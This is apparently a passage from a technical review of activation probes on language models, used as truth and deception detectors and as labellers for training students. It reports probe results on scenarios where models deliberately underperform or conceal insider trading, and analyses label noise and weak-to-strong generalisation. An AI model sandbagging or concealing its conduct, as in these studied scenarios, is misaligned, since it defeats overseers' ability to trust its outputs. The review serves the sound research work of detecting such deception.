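Probes with similar scores in the first column have very different scores in the second. In the compliance test, every earlier probe scored far below chance except one that had ranked most of the original responses backwards. The probes that scored below chance seem to have learned, in part, to detect whether a response follows instructions. If one of them were used to label training data, it would tend to mark wrong answers as correct when the prompt asks for wrong answers.

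The new probe builds on the one trained on simple facts, so the researchers could measure what each change contributed. Reading the hidden state at the end of the model's turn instead of at the statement's last token raised the AUC on the test with the same character prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Switching to chat format lowered it slightly, to 0.885. Adding questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, labelled according to the facts, raised it to 0.975. The composition of the training data accounts for about a quarter of the total gain on this test, and the choice of token accounts for most of the rest. In the compliance test, the added questions raised the AUC from 0.105 to 1.000, so composition accounts for nearly all of the gain.

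That last figure is unsurprising, because the researchers added the questions to separate truth from compliance. The gain on the character data is better evidence, though the new probe's AUC on Gemma 3 27B was only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three conflict tests with AUCs of at least 0.99 but had an AUC of 0.171 with the same character prompt, so some unidentified factor must also mislead probes.

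### Missing information or a badly chosen direction

When a probe fails on new data, the hidden states may not contain the answer in a usable form, or the probe may be reading the wrong direction. One can usually tell which by labelling some of the new data, training a second probe on it at the same layer, and testing that probe on held-out examples. If the second probe works, the first was reading the wrong direction. If the second also fails despite having enough examples, better training data will not help a probe of that type at that layer. One would have to read another layer, use a stronger model, or let the model reason before reading its states.

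In many of the documented failures, the hidden states still contain the relevant information, but the probe has learned a direction that doesn't work on the new data. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play stories and tested it on scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B deliberately underperforms. The probe's AUC was 0.606, while a probe trained on those scenarios reached 0.869. By contrast, counting within a list of cities was hard even for a probe trained on that task, so this failure looks more like missing information.

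### More varied training data

Training a probe on varied data breaks accidental links between truth and style. The clearest success with this approach is Ying and colleagues' joint probe. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on word definitions, which cover many subjects, transferred better than one trained on the locations of cities.

Varied training data helps most when some of it is close to the new data. In Stacey and colleagues' experiments with Llama, probes trained on several datasets, including some for the same task as the test data, scored 0.46, compared with 0.26 for probes trained on one dataset for that task. When all the training data came from a different task, using several datasets instead of one raised the score only from 0.32 to 0.35. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that mixing trivia and arithmetic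 questions improved probes on related tasks but not reliably on MMLU or GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Another option is to train a separate probe for each kind of data. In Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a single deception probe improved AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. The choice of instruction pair used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, so a poorly chosen pair can lower performance more than most other design decisions.

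### Choosing a subspace before training

Yoo and Skapars tried to prevent the probe from using misleading directions. They used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the hidden states for the role-play stories varied most, then trained probes on selected subsets of those directions.

To find out whether a good subset of directions exists, they added directions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new scenarios. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play stories. With about 14 directions, the AUC on deliberate underperformance rose from 0.606 to 0.832. With about 15, the AUC on scenarios where the model conceals insider trading in a report rose from 0.706 to 0.929. Most of the directions that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily were not among the useful ones.

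That search needs labels from the new data. To avoid needing them, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight stories with the highest values along each direction and the eight with the lowest. The language model described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 directions that received the top rating twice. A probe trained on these reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the label-guided search. On deliberate underperformance it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. So far, the method has been tested on only one model and one training dataset.

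### A few examples from the new setting

The most direct remedy is to label a small sample of the new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise when a request could have serious consequences. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training, then applied the probes to other data, including medical notes. Further training on 32 examples from the new setting clearly improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to do the same task. The original training data remained useful even with 256 new examples, so it is better to add new examples to the original data than to replace it.

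The new examples do not need to be balanced between positive and negative cases. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) obtained useful probes from very few positive cases by adding many negative ones, but it tested them on spam detection, which is easy for modern language models. Very small samples are still risky. *FiSeR* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, found that after one method was refitted on five examples, its AUC averaged 0.69 but varied by about 0.27 from sample to sample.

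Even without labels for the new data, one can detect that they are unfamiliar and rely less on the probe. Stacey and colleagues measured the distance between each question's hidden state and the training data. The greater the distance, the less weight they gave the probe and the more they gave the answer's probability. On short answers from Llama, this combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and between 0.57 and 0.61 on new data, never worse than the answer's probability alone. It did not work for long answers, where the answer's probability was no better than a random ranking.

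## What do errors in probe labels do to the model trained on them?

A student model can learn the right answers from partly wrong labels if it cannot detect a pattern in the errors. If it can, it learns the pattern too, and more labels from the same probe do not help. Two sets of probe labels with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students.

### Random errors

Take a yes-or-no question, and let η be the probability that the right label for a given input is "yes". Suppose that chance flips every label with probability e, whatever the input. A "yes" in the training data is then either a true "yes" that survived or a "no" that flipped, so its probability is

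η̃ = (1 − e)η + e(1 − η)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(η − ½)

If e is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so η̃ is above one half exactly when η is. The best decision for every input stays the same, but η̃ is only 1 − 2e times as far from one half as η is. With 10% errors, an input whose correct label is "yes" 60% of the time is labeled "yes" 58% of the time.

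A weaker signal requires more data. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so at an error rate of e, a student needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn equally well. This factor is 1.6 at 10% errors, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) adjust the training loss for the noise and prove a bound that implies the same increase in labels, because the part that depends on sampling grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e). On a synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

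Unequal error rates change the best decision. Suppose a probe labels 30% of the true "yes" cases "no" but makes no other mistakes. If the true probability of "yes" is η, the probability of a "yes" label is η̃ = 0.7η. This exceeds 0.5 only when η is above about 0.71, so the student will say "yes" too rarely. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 corrects this exactly.

### Same accuracy, different students

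The equation for equal flip rates also holds if the flip rate e varies from input to input. The best decision stays the same for inputs where e is below one half and reverses where e is above one half.

Suppose a probe produces 10,000 labels, of which 1,000 are wrong. Assume that each input has one right answer and that the student can learn it. If the errors are spread evenly, every kind of input has nine right labels for each wrong one. The student can then approach 100% accuracy, and the labels are about as useful as 6,400 gold labels.

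Now suppose that all 1,000 errors fall on informally worded inputs, which make up a tenth of the data, so that every label in that group is wrong. A student that can recognise informal wording will fit the labels perfectly by learning the right answers for formal inputs and the opposite answers for informal ones. Training on 100,000 such labels would only make it more confident in those answers. A student that cannot detect the wording could not distinguish these errors from random ones, and would not learn them.

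| Errors | Student | Accuracy on informal inputs | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Any capable student | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| All on informal inputs | Recognises the wording | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| All on informal inputs | Does not recognise it | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The last column shows a trap. A developer who tests students on held-out probe labels will prefer the one that copied the errors.

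Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that the student inherits the label errors it can represent and filters out the rest. The proof covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer on a frozen model. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

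Without gold labels, one cannot tell whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels has lower or higher error than the supervisor. Li and Cai construct two cases with identical inputs and supervisor labels. When a student is trained on one supervisor's labels, its squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one case and 1 higher in the other.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

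Much of the current research on this question goes back to Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model from the GPT-4 family on gold labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To see what the larger model could have achieved, they also fine-tuned it on gold labels. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

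(student − supervisor) / (student trained on gold labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the gold-trained student 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperform their supervisors, but the size of the improvement varies widely. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered on 22 language tasks was about 25%. The share was usually about 10% for predicting which chatbot response people prefer, and close to zero for chess puzzles with the smallest supervisors. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the 25% on language tasks to nearly 80%.

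These gains probably occur because a large pretrained model already represents the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. A student trained on probe labels is often less likely to represent the task already. In Probe-KD, for example, the student was far smaller than the model whose hidden states the probe read.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the kind of error matters, using linear probes as both supervisors and students. Each supervisor read only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor. When they instead flipped gold labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

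In a more extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's verdict as an opinion, which made it trivial to copy. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, and with the confidence term it fell from about 80% to about 5%.

Without such help, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human errors, because language models learn to predict what people would say. The same concern applies to labels from a probe that has learned to reproduce its human annotators' mistakes.

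### When students start to copy

Students tend to learn the right pattern before they learn the errors. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, describe how networks fit the correctly labelled examples first. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse within one pass through the data. On language tasks, using gold labels to choose when to stop recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 more than using the supervisor's labels to choose. Burns and colleagues regard this as cheating because their set-up assumes that the student has no gold labels, but anyone training a probe has some and could set a few aside to decide when to stop.

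Later theory supports this account. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small student network trained on labels from a simpler teacher. With abundant data, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but too much training could undo the benefit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations relied on a student with more capacity than its teacher, on different or heavier regularisation, or on early stopping.

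How much a student improves on its teacher depends on the target and on when training stops. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that in favourable cases the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. In other cases, the student may improve less or not at all.

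Systematic bias is harder to overcome. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, prove that in one family of models, a student trained to match a biased teacher can keep a constant error however much data it gets. They instead train the teacher on the student's errors on gold-labelled data, use it to predict the student's errors on unlabelled data, and adjust the student to correct them. They repeat this over several rounds.

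The mix of examples also affects whether a student outperforms its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right answer, as when most pictures of cows show pastures. In their theoretical model, a student given enough labels always outperforms its teacher if exceptions are equally common in the teacher's gold data and in the data the teacher labels, but can fail to do so even with unlimited labels if the proportions differ. This is another reason to train probes on gold examples that resemble the data to be labelled. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved it across ten teacher-student pairs.

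The highest reported recovery comes from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a dataset of chat preferences, with small Qwen models as teacher and student. The best of these methods recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents reached 97% within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, trained a probe on the student's hidden states by contrast-consistent search and gave little weight to labels that disagreed with the probe.

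However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap each attempt recovered. That score depends on gold labels, so the agents had feedback that someone with only unlabelled data would lack. Another of the agents' methods targets systematic errors by estimating how the teacher's error rate varies with features such as its confidence. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

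### Auditing the labels

The simplest check on probe labels is to draw some at random and compare them with gold labels. The probe must not have trained on these examples. If p is the share of n checked labels that are right, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the accuracy of the whole set:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If 180 of 200 labels are right, the range runs from about 85% to 93%. Checking 800 labels instead would roughly halve its width.

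That range describes the average and doesn't measure accuracy within rare groups. Suppose 1% of the inputs belong to a group in which every label is wrong. A random sample of 200 inputs will contain two from this group on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. These wrong labels lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, but a capable student model may learn to answer every question in the group wrongly.

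Rare groups therefore need samples of their own. An auditor can divide the data by topic, source, length, wording, the probe's confidence, or whether the probe agrees with the model's answer, and check perhaps 50 labels from each group. If all 50 are right, the group's error rate is probably below 6%. Far fewer labels are enough to find the most harmful failures, where most of a group's labels are wrong. If 20 out of 20 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the group's error rate starts at 84%.

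Reading the errors also helps, because a count doesn't show whether they share a feature. In the example with 10,000 labels, a random audit of 200 would find about 20 errors whether they were spread evenly or concentrated in informally worded inputs. About two of those errors would have informal wording if they were spread evenly, compared with all 20 if they were concentrated. But an auditor can only spot a shared feature that is visible in the text, and if the experts who supply the gold labels share a misconception with the probe, the audit will count the resulting errors as correct labels.

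Gold labels can also help choose between probes. Li and Cai show that the number of gold labels needed depends on how many candidate supervisors there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the student's representation. Choosing between two probes requires estimating only one unknown quantity.

### How to spend the gold labels

A developer with few gold labels and many unlabelled inputs can train the student directly on the gold labels. Alternatively, the developer can use the gold labels to fine-tune the teacher or train a probe, and then use that teacher or probe to label the remaining inputs.

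The formula for random errors gives a rough estimate of what extra probe labels are worth. If 500 gold labels produce a probe that is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each probe label is worth a quarter of a gold one. Matching the original 500 would take 2,000 probe labels, and 20,000 would be worth 5,000 gold ones. Systematic errors would make the probe labels worth less, and could make a large set of them worse than the 500 gold labels alone.

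In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off with labels from a small language model, assuming that each cost a tenth as much as a gold label. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the small model's labels first, then on the gold labels. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks, with the budget expressed as the number of gold labels it would buy.

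| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Cheap labels worked best for very small budgets and gold labels for large ones. At a budget of 257, it was best to spend roughly half the money on each. The range of budgets in which cheap labels help seems to shrink as student models get larger. On the exam benchmark MMLU, 256 to 1,024 gold labels brought out most of Llama 3 70B's knowledge, but did not do so reliably for the 8B model.

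These results somewhat overstate the value of cheap labels, because the small model was trained on 8,000 gold labels, more than any budget in the table could buy. The gold labels used to train a probe must come out of the same budget, though a probe may need far fewer.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe on 500 gold labels showing which of two responses people prefer, used the probe to label more pairs, and trained language models on the resulting data. Models trained only on gold labels needed 1,000 to 2,500 of them, two to five times as many, to do better. Performance began to rise once the probe had about 100 training examples. On two other datasets, however, models trained on probe labels "often" beat models trained on random labels, a weak baseline, and only occasionally beat those trained on the original labels.

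Older work suggests that the student should also be trained on the gold labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) tested methods that learn from weak (noisy) labels and also use a clean validation set. Fine-tuning on that validation set alone beat these methods in almost all cases. When the methods could also train on the clean examples, they barely beat fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the clean ones, even with as few as five clean examples per class.

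Fine-tuning the teacher usually gives more accurate labels than a probe but takes more compute. On a subset of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, models fine-tuned on gold labels averaged 82%, while linear probes on final hidden states averaged 72%. Fine-tuning on the weak supervisor's labels and then training a probe on gold labels reached 78%. On Brown and Russell's algebra problems, the fine-tuned teacher beat the probe by only two points.

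Labels from several models are another cheap option, especially if one keeps only the labels the models agree on. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), a study of checking company reports against accounting standards, compared 4,930 examples that language models had labelled unanimously with 1,616 that people had labelled, and found statistically indistinguishable results. But models can agree on a wrong label, so these labels need the same audit as a probe's.

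With 1,000 gold labels, one could set aside 200 for the audit and train a probe on the other 800. One student would train on the probe's labels and then on the 800 gold labels, and a second would train only on the 800 gold labels. Comparing the two on the 200 audit examples requires only one extra training run, but that sample is large enough to detect only large differences.
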